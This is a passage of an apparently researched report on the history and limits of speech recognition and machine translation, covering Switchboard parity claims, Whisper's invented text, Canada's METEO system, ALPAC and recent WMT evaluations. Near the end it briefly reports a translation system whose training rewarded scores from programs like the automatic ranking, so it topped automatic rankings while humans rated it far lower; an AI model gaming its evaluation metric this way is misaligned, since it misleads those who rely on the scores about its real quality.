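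The comparison with paid human transcribers is more favourable to the machines. With the corrected answer key and scoring, Microsoft's service had a word error rate of 4.5% and cost 3.3 cents per minute. Two human services that labelled the speakers had rates of 4.8% and 4.3%, at $1.25 and $2.75 per minute. For clear telephone calls, the human services therefore cost about 38 and 83 times as much as Microsoft's for about the same word error rate.

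Faria and colleagues also measured precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, which does not penalise omissions. The human services scored 97.2% to 97.5% and the commercial recognisers 93.0% to 96.4%. People left out more words, but the words they wrote down were more likely to be correct. IBM's research system scored higher than both groups, at 98.1%.

### What Switchboard left out

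Hannun compared claiming human-level recognition from Switchboard results to judging a self-driving car after a test in one town on a sunny day without traffic. Switchboard's speakers are native English speakers, mostly American, and its recordings have little background noise and keep each side of the conversation separate. In a moving car, noise can have about three times the power of the speech. People cope with this fairly well, but the recognisers of 2017 got worse much faster as noise increased. They also performed poorly when several people talked into one microphone. Microsoft's own announcement also listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

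The IBM model with an error rate of 7.2% on the 2000 Switchboard test had higher error rates even on other American telephone calls. Its rates were between 9.6% and 10.7% on four other sets of calls from the same period, and 12.7% on CallHome.

Accents and dialects are a more serious problem because the errors fall on particular people, so a system with an acceptable average error rate can still barely work for many of its users. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the cause was the acoustic models rather than differences in vocabulary or grammar. Both error rates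 are far above the 5% that the industry had reported three years earlier.

The word error rate counts all words equally, so it also doesn't distinguish errors that change the meaning from those that don't. In Hannun's example, dropping "up" from "let's meet up Tuesday" does no harm, but writing "today" for "Tuesday" gives the reader the wrong day. At a word error rate of 5%, about 64% of 20-word sentences would contain a mistake if errors were independent. How many of those sentences would mislead the reader depends on which words are wrong. In Hannun's experience, human transcribers made fewer and milder errors of meaning than machines.

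### Invented text

Newer recognisers can keep producing plausible text when there is little or no speech to transcribe, a mistake that hardly arose in the Switchboard papers. Microsoft's 2016 system did add words that nobody had said, at a rate of 0.7% on Switchboard, but they were mostly short ones such as "I" and "and". Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, writes its transcript one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far as well as on the sound. This makes its output fluent, but it also makes the newer kind of mistake possible.

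In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that the transcripts of roughly 1% of the audio segments they tested contained whole phrases or sentences that had no basis in the recording. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because the invented text included violence or made-up associations between people. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as do many people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

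The word error rate is a poor indicator of invented sentences. Suppose (the numbers are illustrative) that one segment in 100 gains an invented ten-word sentence and that segments average 20 words. This adds only 0.5 percentage points to the error rate, less than the difference between two of IBM's transcribers. But a recording of 100 segments would have a 63% chance of containing at least one invented sentence if they occurred independently. Because they cluster in transcripts of speakers with long pauses, some recordings would have several and many would have none.

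Readers can tell that a garbled phrase is wrong, but an invented sentence reads fluently, so the only sure way to catch it is to check the audio. Human transcribers tend to omit words instead. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* suggests that they omit more words than the machine partly because they prefer not to write down what they are unsure of.

### Forecasts for 2030

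Forecasts about speech recognition have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1976 Reddy predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years. It took longer, but cost far less. *Rest in Peas* declared the field dead a year before Seide and colleagues published their result. In May 2015 IBM's researchers extrapolated from past trends and expected human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. Microsoft claimed it 17 months after that forecast and met IBM's stricter standard after 27 months.

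The boldest of the forecasts for 2030 that Hannun published in August 2021 was that software would do 99% of transcription work, such as captioning videos and transcribing interviews and lectures, while people checked quality and dealt with difficult passages. The prices and error rates that Faria and colleagues found a few months later make this plausible for clear recordings, but they do not show what share of the work machines had taken over. The forecast is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a service would count as automated even if a person listened to every machine transcript, which would leave much of the labour in place.

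Hannun expected researchers to stop publishing papers whose main result is a lower word error rate on a standard test, because such gains were no longer a good measure of practical value. The errors in Switchboard's reference transcripts and the invented text in Whisper's output support his reasoning, whether or not researchers stop publishing such papers.

He also thought that recognisers would pass several possible transcripts to the next program instead of just one. Faria and colleagues tested an ordinary research system with an error rate of 5.9%. When they used the correct transcript to pick the best of up to ten alternatives for each phrase, the rate fell to 1.1%. A real program doesn't have the correct transcript, but it may have other information that helps it choose. AT&T's system, for example, checked whether spoken card numbers were valid.

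Hannun also predicted that pretraining on speech without transcripts would become as common in speech recognition as similar pretraining already was in language software. Whisper instead learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, but one system is not enough to judge a forecast about the whole field.

His forecast for voice assistants has been less accurate. He expected them to improve only incrementally until 2030, because understanding language had become the bottleneck and he did not think anyone would solve it by then. He was right about the bottleneck, but language models that can hold long spoken conversations arrived well before 2030.

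### Where people still check

Speech recognition now runs without a separate checker in voice search, voice commands and dictated text messages, all of which Hannun counted as everyday uses in 2021. The speaker can usually see the result and try again, so a mistake takes a few seconds to fix. Knowledge about the user also narrows the task, as AT&T's five-word menu did for collect calls. Hannun cites a study in which a recogniser found only 2.4% of the names in requests such as "call Anna" without the user's contact list, and 73.5% with it. Automatic captions often run unchecked too, although the viewer may have no other way of knowing what the speaker said.

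Court records, published interviews and medical notes still need a person to take responsibility for them. Software drafts medical notes from recorded consultations, and the doctor reads and signs them. The doctor was in the room and may well notice a wrong diagnosis, but a wrong dose or a remark the patient never made is easier to miss, particularly at the end of a long day. Checking the whole note against the recording would take longer than writing it by hand.

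## Translating Canadian weather bulletins since 1977

Machine translation was in regular use fifteen years before AT&T began automating collect calls. Canada issues its weather forecasts in English and French, and on 25 May 1977 a program called METEO started translating some of the English ones into French. TAUM, a research group at the Université de Montréal, had developed it for the federal Translation Bureau. According to *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), the idea came from one of the bureau's weather translators, who thought such repetitive and limited texts might suit a machine.

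Before METEO, a translator picked the English bulletins out of a stream of teletype data and typed a French version, under pressure to finish within 30 minutes. Kittredge, in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, reports that the translators found the stock phrases boring and made many mistakes. Few stayed longer than six months.

### How METEO worked

Forecasters wrote in a telegraphic style without main verbs. Virtually all their sentences belonged to one of five types, depending on whether they described, for example, wind speeds or temperatures. The most important type followed the pattern

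(atmospheric condition) (modification) (place) (time),

in which only the first part was compulsory. "Fog along the coast this evening" fits the pattern, with a condition, a place and a time.

METEO first looked up every word in a dictionary, which gave its part of speech, its kind of meaning and its French equivalent. It then parsed the sentence by combining the words into phrases that its grammar allowed, and the phrases into one of the five sentence types. Further rules put the French words in the right order and made the adjectives agree with their nouns.

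If a word was missing from the dictionary, or the sentence was ambiguous or fitted no pattern, METEO sent the whole sentence to a translator's screen rather than guess or translate part of it. Chow had analysed the same option to decline for character recognition, but METEO had no confidence score and simply declined whatever its grammar did not cover. In the early years, translators did not correct the sentences it accepted, apart from occasional spot checks.

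Around 1981 the bureau's weather section had to translate about 18,000 words a day. About 11,000 of them went to METEO, which translated about 80% without human help, or roughly half of the section's total. The other 7,000 words, from texts such as ice warnings and general weather summaries, went straight to human translators. With METEO, the bureau extended its French service across the country without hiring more staff.

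Most of the rejected sentences contained errors of punctuation, spelling or layout. Words missing from the dictionary also caused many rejections, and unusual grammar caused the fewest. But the sentences with unusual grammar included some of the most important, because forecasters tended to abandon the telegraphic style when the weather was dangerous. Kittredge's example is an instruction in a Winnipeg report to be "on the lookout for these severe weather conditions". Such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text. Covering them would have required a much larger program, with no guarantee of good translations, so he thought it more efficient to leave them to a person.

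Thouin wrote that the linguistic model had "reached some kind of ceiling" and that it did not seem economic to spend much more effort on rare cases. By this report's definition that is a stall, but as with NYNEX's telephone numbers, the system was already saving a lot of work. METEO remained in use into the 2000s. Thouin also thought it unwise that translators could not reread and correct the sentences METEO had accepted. Hardly anyone was checking for silent errors, although METEO's strict grammar made them unlikely.

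### How many sentences needed changes

The Translation Bureau tested a later version, METEO 2, in 1985. *From the Real World to Real Words* reports that the system had to translate at least 80% of sentences well enough that nobody needed to edit them. Elliott Macklovitch compared METEO's translations of 1,257 sentences from a single 24-hour period with the final revised versions and found that only 11% differed.

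That is well within the requirement, but Macklovitch left out differences caused by typing errors and omissions in the English. These faults had been the main reason for rejections, so the translators probably had to deal with more than 11% of sentences. Even a rate of 11% affects most bulletins. If errors were independent, 69% of ten-sentence bulletins would need at least one change.

Twenty years later, Langlais and colleagues built a replacement from about 4.2 million English sentences and their published French translations. The forecasts were repetitive. In the set the researchers used for development, 83% of the sentences had already occurred word for word in the training data. The training data contained about 489,000 different English sentences, but a system that stored only the 18,872 most common ones translated almost as well as one that stored them all. The other 96% had each appeared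 fewer than ten times in two years.

The researchers' basic statistical system assembled its translations from short phrases. On the test set, 32% of its sentences differed from the published French, rising to 67% for sentences absent from the training data. Adding a small neural network to choose between candidate translations cut these rates to 25% and 64%. The best version reused stored translations for repeated sentences and sent only new ones to the statistical system. Its overall error rate was 21%, narrowly missing the old requirement.

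These figures overstate the real errors, because the test counted a sentence as wrong if it differed by a single word from the one published translation, and the published translations were inconsistent. If new sentences were as common in the test set as in the development set, they account for only about 11 percentage points of the basic system's 32% error rate. The other 21 points come from sentences the system had already seen with a translation, which suggests that many of them were not real mistakes. For about 7% of all repeated sentences, even the stored translation did not match the published one. In an informal check of a random sample of mismatches, people found 77% acceptable. If the same held for the best version of the system, only about 5% of its sentences were really faulty.

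METEO's 11% came from an easier comparison than the new system faced. Macklovitch compared METEO's output with a corrected copy of the same output, and revisers usually leave acceptable sentences alone. The new system had to match French text that METEO had mostly written, so an equally good sentence in different words counted as an error.

### The Atlanta Olympics

The US National Weather Service needed French forecasts for the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta within ten minutes of the English ones. It hired the company that had long maintained METEO. The company's owners, Chandioux and Grimaila, describe the project in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*. American forecasters wrote too differently from Canadian ones for the company to reuse the old grammar as it was, and it had less than five months to produce a new one. The company asked for sample texts by the forecasters who would work at the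 Games, but those forecasters didn't report for duty until the last days of June.

Over the 16 days of the Games, METEO 96 processed 1,708 reports containing 306,000 words. The company kept updating the language model based on the previous days' reports and delivered nine versions. One forecaster had started to write "tommorrow", and over a few days "Georgia Horse Park" became "Horse Park" and then "GHP". Engineers cannot finish working through a long tail of variations like these, because the people who write the texts keep adding to it.

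Chandioux and Grimaila call the translations "near perfect (93.2%)" but do not explain how they calculated the figure. Three bilingual Canadian meteorologists post-edited the output, two working each day. Together, the two edited about 19,000 words a day, which the company says would take nine professional translators. By that comparison, each was about four and a half times as productive as a translator without METEO. But much of the material was easy because another program had generated the standard forecasts, which needed little if any revision.

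By then, translators at the Translation Bureau also post-edited METEO's output in Canada, so Thouin's wish for a human check had come true.

### Aircraft manuals

TAUM had meanwhile tried to repeat its success with aircraft maintenance manuals, in the TAUM-Aviation project, which Kittredge dates from 1976. One aircraft came with 90 million words of documentation, which the four qualified translators would have needed well over ten years to translate into French. By then the aircraft might have been obsolete.

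The manuals had a far larger vocabulary than the forecasts and much harder grammar. In a phrase like "wing fold logic tree diagram", the program had to work out which nouns belonged together. Translation also required some knowledge of aircraft. "Replace" is *remplacer* in French for a part that mechanics routinely exchange, such as a filter, but *remettre en place* ("put back") for a wing. The developers had to record such distinctions in the dictionary, and a specialist could spend several months on a thousand entries. At three months per thousand, a dictionary of 20,000 terms would take one person five years.

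Independent evaluators tested the system on new manuals about hydraulics, and the government published their report in June 1981. The program translated somewhat more than half of the sentences, titles and labels, generally into acceptable but heavy French. But a reviser needed at least twice as long to correct the machine's text as to correct a human first draft. Including revision, machine translation cost over 18 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation. The machine eliminated the translator's first draft but added work for revisers, who earned much more than translators.

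Kittredge noted that most of the faults were of types with known solutions. But it was hard to predict how quickly the system would improve, because a change in one part could affect the rest. He concluded that the most complex technical texts were not yet ready for commercial machine translation.

METEO and TAUM-Aviation both left a good share of their input untranslated. METEO saved money because people could use nearly all of its translations, while TAUM-Aviation's still needed slow and expensive revision.

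### An AI draft and one translator on duty

METEO could not handle Canada's weather alerts, and in 2005 people still translated them from scratch. *Designing a machine translation system for Canadian weather warnings* (Gotti, Langlais and Lapalme, 2013) describes a statistical system built for this purpose. An AI tool trained on 20 years of the bureau's translations now drafts reports and alerts. According to *Translating Mother Nature*, an undated Public Services and Procurement Canada article that appears to be from 2023 or later, nine translators revise the drafts, working in shifts around the clock, usually with one person on duty. A tornado warning has to be ready in less than two minutes.

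In February 2024, Environment Canada asked companies whether they could replace its current translation process with a fully automated one, in its *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024). The document includes several draft translations alongside the revised versions, and some of the drafts are poor. One translated "Hurricane Lee" as "l'ouragan vents" ("hurricane winds") and called the storm "vents" throughout. In another draft about the same September storm, bands of heavy rain became bands of snow, and effects that the forecaster had called "indirectly related to the hurricane" became directly related to it.

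The draft translation of a statement about cold weather on the Prairies had a subtler mistake. The forecaster wrote that a cold front would bring Arctic air, and the draft added showers, in fluent French. Such an addition is as hard to notice as the made-up sentences in Whisper's transcripts.

Environment Canada chose these examples to illustrate the process, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that quality varies widely with the type of text. A draft of an ordinary snowfall warning needed mostly small wording changes, while the hurricane statements needed rewriting almost line by line. Those statements were nearly 500 words long, whereas 98% of the files the bureau translated in 2022–23 had fewer than 200 words. The tool therefore seems weakest on rare texts about dangerous weather, the kind that METEO's grammar also could not handle.

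METEO would have rejected most sentences in a hurricane statement. The newer tool produces some French for every sentence but doesn't flag its errors, so a person has to read the whole text. Environment Canada asked suppliers for a way to detect suspicious translations and send them for validation, which would restore some of what METEO did by rejecting sentences.

Better drafts would not necessarily reduce the number of translators, because the bureau needs someone on duty at all hours regardless of how many errors the drafts contain. In 2022–23 it translated about 39,300 alerts and bulletins totalling 2.15 million words. That averages about 250 words an hour, roughly the pace of a professional translator who produces 2,000 words in an eight-hour day without a machine. One person on duty could therefore almost keep up with the average load unaided. The machine matters for speed and for busy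 days like 24 December 2022, when the team handled 440 reports with more than 33,000 words.

### Warnings without a reviser in the United States

The US National Weather Service publishes some AI translations that nobody has checked. It began its translation programme in 2021 and chose LILT to supply the software. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of both organisations, describes how the system works. Forecasters in Puerto Rico first used it to draft Spanish versions of hurricane bulletins, which they then corrected. Translating a public advisory had taken them 45 minutes to an hour. With the software, it took 10 to 15 minutes in 2022 and 5 to 7 minutes in 2023, as the system learned from their corrections.

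Urgent warnings can go straight from the model to the public. LILT's accuracy score, which had reached 99% for the hurricane bulletins, compares the model's suggestions with human edits, so it can't be calculated for unedited translations. The weather service instead has a second model translate the text back into English and compares the result with the original. This check is crude. The system's Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" matched the preferred human translation exactly, but the English back-translation scored 6.6 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, where anything below 15 counts as bad. The measure is known to work poorly on short phrases.

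The programme paused in April 2025. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026) quotes an official who attributed the pause to "a contract lapse". The programme had evidently resumed by June 2025, when 30 local forecast offices were taking part. The National Hurricane Center made AI-translated Spanish versions of several bulletins official from that year's hurricane season.

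### Why Canada still pays for revision

Canadian law requires the government to publish alerts in English and French at the same time and in equal quality. That allows machine translation if it is accurate enough, but makes mistakes harder to excuse. The American website carries a notice that its translation may contain errors and that "the English text is always the authorized version". A Canadian agency cannot treat its French warnings as secondary to the English ones.

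An American office with no Vietnamese-speaking staff must often choose between an unchecked Vietnamese warning and none at all, and even an imperfect translation may save lives. Canadians already get a checked translation within minutes, so automation is worthwhile only if the time it saves outweighs the errors it lets through. That time is valuable because an alert cannot go out in either language until the translation is ready, so English speakers also wait for the French reviser when a tornado approaches.

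To test how much harm an unrevised translation could do, Ayvazyan and colleagues had ChatGPT translate earthquake survival instructions and asked translation students what the text told them to do. The English warned people not to shelter in most doorways, but only 44% of the Spanish-speaking students understood the translation correctly, and 34% of the Chinese-speaking students misunderstood theirs. The Chinese for "drop to the ground" led many Chinese-speaking students to choose a picture of someone lying face down, which is dangerous in an earthquake. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult passages, and they did not test a human translation for comparison. Some of the errors they found in October 2024 had disappeared from ChatGPT's output six months later.

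They argue that such messages would still need a human reviser, partly because someone has to take responsibility for errors and delays. One of their students made the same point about the deadly 2024 floods in Valencia, where late and vague alerts led to court proceedings. Responsibility is a weak reason for paying a night shift, since an agency can be accountable for a machine it chooses to use. The drafts about Hurricane Lee are a stronger reason. Canada could let the machine publish routine snowfall warnings and send only unusual texts to a person, but somebody would still have to be on duty at night, because hurricanes and tornadoes arrive then too.

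## Translating any text, from the 1966 ALPAC report to language models

In 1966, eleven years before METEO began translating weather bulletins, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that machines could not usefully translate general scientific text and would not do so soon. The committee of American scientists advised the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, mostly in the hope of reading Russian science in English. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, wrote the 1969 letter that stopped speech recognition research there.

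### What ALPAC measured

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning a text into a useful translation without human editing. By that definition, no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed people to edit its output, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations.

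The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One listed every possible meaning of a word, such as "safe/not dangerous/secure", and left the choice to the reader. The Russian for guinea pigs is literally "sea pigs", and another system translated only the first word, producing "sea SVINKI". The US Air Force's system wrote "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the Russian meant cells of different tissues, because Russian uses the same word for cells and cages, and the same word for tissues and fabrics.

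Ten years earlier, Georgetown and IBM had demonstrated a program that produced sentences like "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil". This output was much easier to read because the researchers had chosen simple sentences for the demonstration. ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

The committee also had better evidence than samples. In 1965 the American Institutes for Research tested how well people could read three translations of the same Russian documents: the Air Force machine's raw output, the same output after post-editing, and a human translation. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine's text than with the human translation.

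| | Physics, raw | Physics, post-edited | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | 10% | 3% | 16% | 5% |
| Slower reading | 21% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| Lower comprehension | 29% | 13% | 25% | 23% |

Readers of the raw output still understood 70% to 75% as much as readers of a human translation. The raw output was a poor substitute for a human translation but much better than no translation. Editing it more than halved the loss of comprehension in physics but hardly reduced the loss in the earth sciences.

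Editing did not save much money either. In ALPAC's own experiment, it took as long as translating from scratch. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for contractors. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its translations better. The machine route was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document, mostly because of editing, production and queues between the steps. By the Air Force's figures, a contractor would usually have returned a text of 10,000 Russian words in about 78 days.

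ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed the machines. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. One subsidised programme received five times as many requests as it could meet, but the committee didn't accept this as evidence of a shortage because it thought demand for almost any free commodity was "insatiable". This was sensible advice for agencies that bought translations, but it meant that ALPAC didn't consider how much people might use a poor translation that cost them nothing.

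The committee preferred machines that helped translators. At a German military agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. Translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

After the report, Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had machine translation projects. Most funded research on computers and language had gone to full-scale translation, according to the historian Hutchins (1996), so the cuts affected much more than one application. Pierce had tried to prevent this by recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research in computational linguistics. But the report effectively ended most research funding for a decade, Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation*.

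### Rules, statistics and neural networks

The systems of the 1960s followed rules that programmers built from linguists' dictionaries and grammars. A larger dictionary left fewer words like "SVINKI" untranslated, but it also gave more words a second or third meaning, so the program needed more rules to choose between them. TAUM-Aviation, the Canadian project for translating aircraft manuals, ran into this problem. In 1981, fifteen years after ALPAC, its edited output still cost more than human translation. The ALPAC and TAUM-Aviation evaluations used different texts and languages, but together they suggest that open-domain translation stalled while METEO was already saving work.

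In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to treat translation the way they treated speech. To translate a French sentence F, their system looked for the English sentence E that maximised

P(F | E) × P(E).

The two terms correspond to a speech recogniser's acoustic model and language model. The program learned both from examples, including the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. Nobody had to write a rule for choosing between "cells" and "cages", because "cells" is far more common next to "tissues".

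Later statistical systems built translations from phrases of a few words each. The wording within a phrase was usually natural, but the phrases fit together poorly. A verb might not agree with a subject several words earlier, or a word might end up in the wrong place. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, still describe errors in agreement and word endings as typical of statistical systems.

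Neural translation, which came into wide use in 2016, removed many of these faults. The network processes the whole sentence, then produces the translation one piece at a time, each based on the original and the pieces already produced. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), people rated translations of isolated, simple sentences by the old system, the new system and human translators. Across six language directions, the new system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between the old system and the human translators. That is the clearest jump in the history of open translation, although it would probably have been smaller on difficult text.

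Neural systems also made the remaining errors harder to notice. A statistical system's mistake often produced a broken sentence, so readers could tell something was wrong. A neural system can leave out a clause or add one and still produce fluent text, much as Whisper can transcribe words that nobody said.

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and translate on request, are also neural networks. They can take in several paragraphs or a whole document and follow instructions about style. But because one model handles many languages, it can answer in the wrong one. In 2025 tests described by Kocmi and colleagues, systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai and standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Some copied large parts of the English original.

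### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, less than two years after its claim about speech, Microsoft announced human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reports results on 2,001 sentences from a standard test. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, which they scored from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Microsoft's best systems met that definition against new professional translations and scored significantly higher than translations by non-professionals.

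One weakness lies in the definition itself. A noisy test finds fewer significant differences, so careless or inexperienced raters make parity easier to reach.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators whether they preferred the machine's translation or a person's. Some judged single sentences and others whole articles. The raters judged adequacy by comparing each translation with the Chinese source, and fluency by reading only the English.

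| | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 41% | 50% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 52% | 37% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 50% | 22% |

The remaining answers were ties. The difference in adequacy was not significant on single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but the professionals significantly preferred the human translation when they read whole documents. They preferred the human translation's fluency even on single sentences, and more strongly on whole documents.

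Some translation mistakes are visible only when sentences are read together. Chinese often omits the subject of a sentence, so a translator must use earlier sentences to choose between "he", "she" and "they". If the machine writes "he" about a woman named in the first paragraph, a rater who sees only that sentence has no reason to object. Similarly, if the machine gives a company two different English names, each may look correct on its own. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep such choices consistent, and the original test could not penalise it for this.

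Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) raised two further objections in *Attaining the Unattainable?* First, about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and here the machine only had to translate it back into its original language. When Toral and colleagues used only sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. Second, professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and distinguished more clearly between human and machine output.

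Microsoft's claim was true of its own test, but the test left out much of what a professional translator does for a reader. The replies also changed how researchers evaluate translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual comparison, now uses texts originally written in the source language and shows annotators several segments of a document together.

### Where machines match people now

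After these changes, human translators lost their lead in many language pairs. WMT's annotators rate human translations alongside machine translations, so the two can be ranked together. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these ranks from the evaluations that used detailed error marking. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the human translation from English into Spanish came eighth of 15, and the two from English into German came sixth and ninth of 19.

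The exception in the first two years was Chinese to English in 2023, the direction of Microsoft's claim, where the human translation ranked twelfth of 16. Annotators found at least one error in 87% of its segments. That probably reflects one poor set of translations more than the quality of translators in general. Across all the language pairs Kim and colleagues examined, the share of human-translated segments with an error ranged from 19% to 87%, so "human level" is an even less stable standard in translation than in speech recognition.

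The 2025 round used harder texts, which the organisers selected partly with a program that predicts difficulty. Human translations were in the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In the other nine, at least one machine translation was significantly better. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the 13 pairs that used the same scoring method. Scores can be compared only within a row.

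| Language pair | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
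| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

People were also ahead from Japanese into Chinese, and level with two machines from English into Korean, though these pairs were scored on a different scale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine in most pairs. People kept a clear lead in Icelandic and Estonian, perhaps because these languages have few speakers and so little text to learn from, though that explanation would also predict a human lead in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, where the machine won.

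Some of these results rest on weak evidence. One annotator judged all the translations from Czech into German, and another judged all those from English into Czech. In Maasai, a professional translation scored less than 10 out of 100 and the annotators barely agreed, so the machine's 0.2-point lead means little. Professionals produced the human translations, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that these translations did not necessarily receive the editing that a sworn translation or a published novel would.

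For Serbian, an experienced researcher marked 40 documents again because the official annotations were inconsistent. The official annotators had marked errors in 19.2% of the human translation's words, but the researcher marked errors in only 7.8%. The researcher's figure for Gemini was 5.8%, so Gemini still had a lower error rate than the human translation, but by a much smaller margin than in the official annotations. The researcher considered slightly more of the human translation exceptionally idiomatic, 4.2% of its words compared with 3.6% of Gemini's.

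Automatic scoring ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one of the language pairs that humans also evaluated. Human annotators usually placed it lower, and in Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 out of 100. The system's training had rewarded it for high scores from programs similar to those used for the automatic ranking.

Speech was the hardest type of text to translate. The best system for Estonian scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction, and the best for Russian scored 77.0 and 94.8. The speech came as automatic transcripts of online videos, which often contained errors. Systems could use the original audio instead, but those that relied on the transcripts carried the errors over into fluent prose.

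The high scores for fiction do not show that machines have mastered literary translation. The English sample was two chapters of one amateur story, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. Annotators who mark errors may also give a high score to a correct but lifeless translation.

### The errors that remain

Separate tests in 2025 looked for particular weaknesses. One tested translation from English to Russian with 465 items similar to exercises for student translators. The best systems often found natural phrasing, but they also carried over English word order and misused verb forms, as beginners do. In Icelandic, systems had considerable trouble with the vocabulary of sports such as chess and gymnastics, where a wrong term can make a sentence unintelligible.

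Another test had systems translate 1,000 first-person product reviews from English into Russian and Serbian, which often require the writer to reveal their gender where English does not. Most systems made the writer a man, and none leaned towards women overall. Seven systems in each language were roughly balanced, but only because they guessed "man" for some products and "woman" for others. Better grammar does not solve this, because the information is missing from the text. A machine that always returns one complete answer cannot ask the customer for it, as a human translator can.

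For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that, in the resulting data, annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and classed 49.1% of the errors as major. These figures don't show how often the best systems still change the meaning of a text, because they combine strong and weak systems and the annotators did not record the type of error.

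### How long editing takes

Quality ratings do not measure how much work is left for people. The longest public series that does comes from Translated, an Italian company that sells machine and human translation. The company tracks how many seconds per word professional translators spend checking and correcting machine output. In 2022 it reported that this time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2, based on edits by 136,000 of its best-performing translators. At those rates, a translator could edit about 1,030 words an hour in 2015 and 1,800 in 2022.

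At this pace editing time halves in just under nine years, which is steady progress but slower than the quality ratings suggest. Part of the reason is that an editor has to read every word even when nothing is wrong. Translated estimates that checking a colleague's translation takes about one second per word. If that second is all reading time, the time spent on the machine's errors fell from 2.5 seconds per word to 1, a drop of 60%. Even if the machine made no errors, an editor checking the whole text would still need about one second per word.

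The company has a commercial interest in this trend, and outsiders have not audited the figures. The mix of texts and translators may also have changed over the seven years. The direction of the trend is still plausible, and there is a large contrast with ALPAC's experiment, in which editing saved no time.

### Free translation without a reviewer

Most machine translation never reaches an editor. In 2016 Google said that its free service translated more than 100 billion words a day for over 500 million users. Professional translators working at 2,000 words a day would need to number 50 million to match that. ALPAC had estimated that the American translation industry employed fewer than 5,000 people, full time and part time. Nearly all of Google's volume was therefore translation that nobody would have paid a person to do. It met the insatiable demand that the committee had set aside.

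These users accept errors because the alternative is usually no translation. Someone reading a foreign hotel review knows that a machine translated it, can often tell when a sentence makes no sense, and loses little if the translation misleads them. A traveller asking for directions can watch the other person's face and try again. In both cases, the person who suffers from a mistake is the one who chose to use the service. Free translation therefore became popular before neural systems arrived, when much of its output was still clumsy.

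Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions, 647 sentences in all, into Spanish and Chinese. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause clinically significant harm.

Those rates are per sentence, but a patient receives a whole set of instructions, which averaged about six and a half sentences. If harmful errors occurred independently, about 12% of the Spanish sets and 42% of the Chinese sets would contain at least one. If they clustered in a few difficult sets, the shares would be lower. A wrong dose reads as smoothly as a correct one, and the patient cannot compare the translation with the English.

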